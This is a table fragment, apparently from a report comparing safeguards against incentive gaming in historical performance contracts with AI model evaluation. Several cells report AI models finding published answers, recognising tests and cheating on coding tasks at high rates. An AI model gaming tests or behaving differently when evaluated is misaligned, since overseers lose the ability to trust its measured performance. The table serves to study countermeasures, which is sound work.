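| Held-out and varied tests | Random assignment of three tests made coaching less profitable | Models find published answers; some may recognise tests | Carries over with checks on real work |
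| Training-data audits | Contracts disagreed about who should check the materials | Evaluators at OpenAI are only starting | Carries over with access; fails for most buyers |
| Outside evaluators | Exposed Texarkana | METR disagreed with Anthropic, which redacted much of its evidence | Carries over with changes |
| Opposed watchdogs | Seattle's union acted as one | No direct test | Carries over if they can see records |
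| Terms fixed in advance | OEO's later changes raised pay sharply | One model's score varied more than twentyfold with the counting rule | Carries over |
| Delayed pay, refunds, bonds | One firm in six had a bond | Fin cancels some charges | Carries over for vendors; fails as a deterrent for models |
| Comparison group under the same checks | OEO's groups were unequal and its controls unmonitored | Maintainers also rejected 32 percent of good human code | Carries over, and works better |
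| Weaker incentives | Theory and Arnold favoured them | No direct test of fees | Carries over |
| Several measures | Worked in Rwanda | Slow replies raised two of Fin's measures together | Carries over if their weaknesses differ |
| Accepted way to report failure | Firms could already complain | Cheating fell from 92 to 1 percent on short problems, but from 66 to 54 on large projects | New, and only partly effective |
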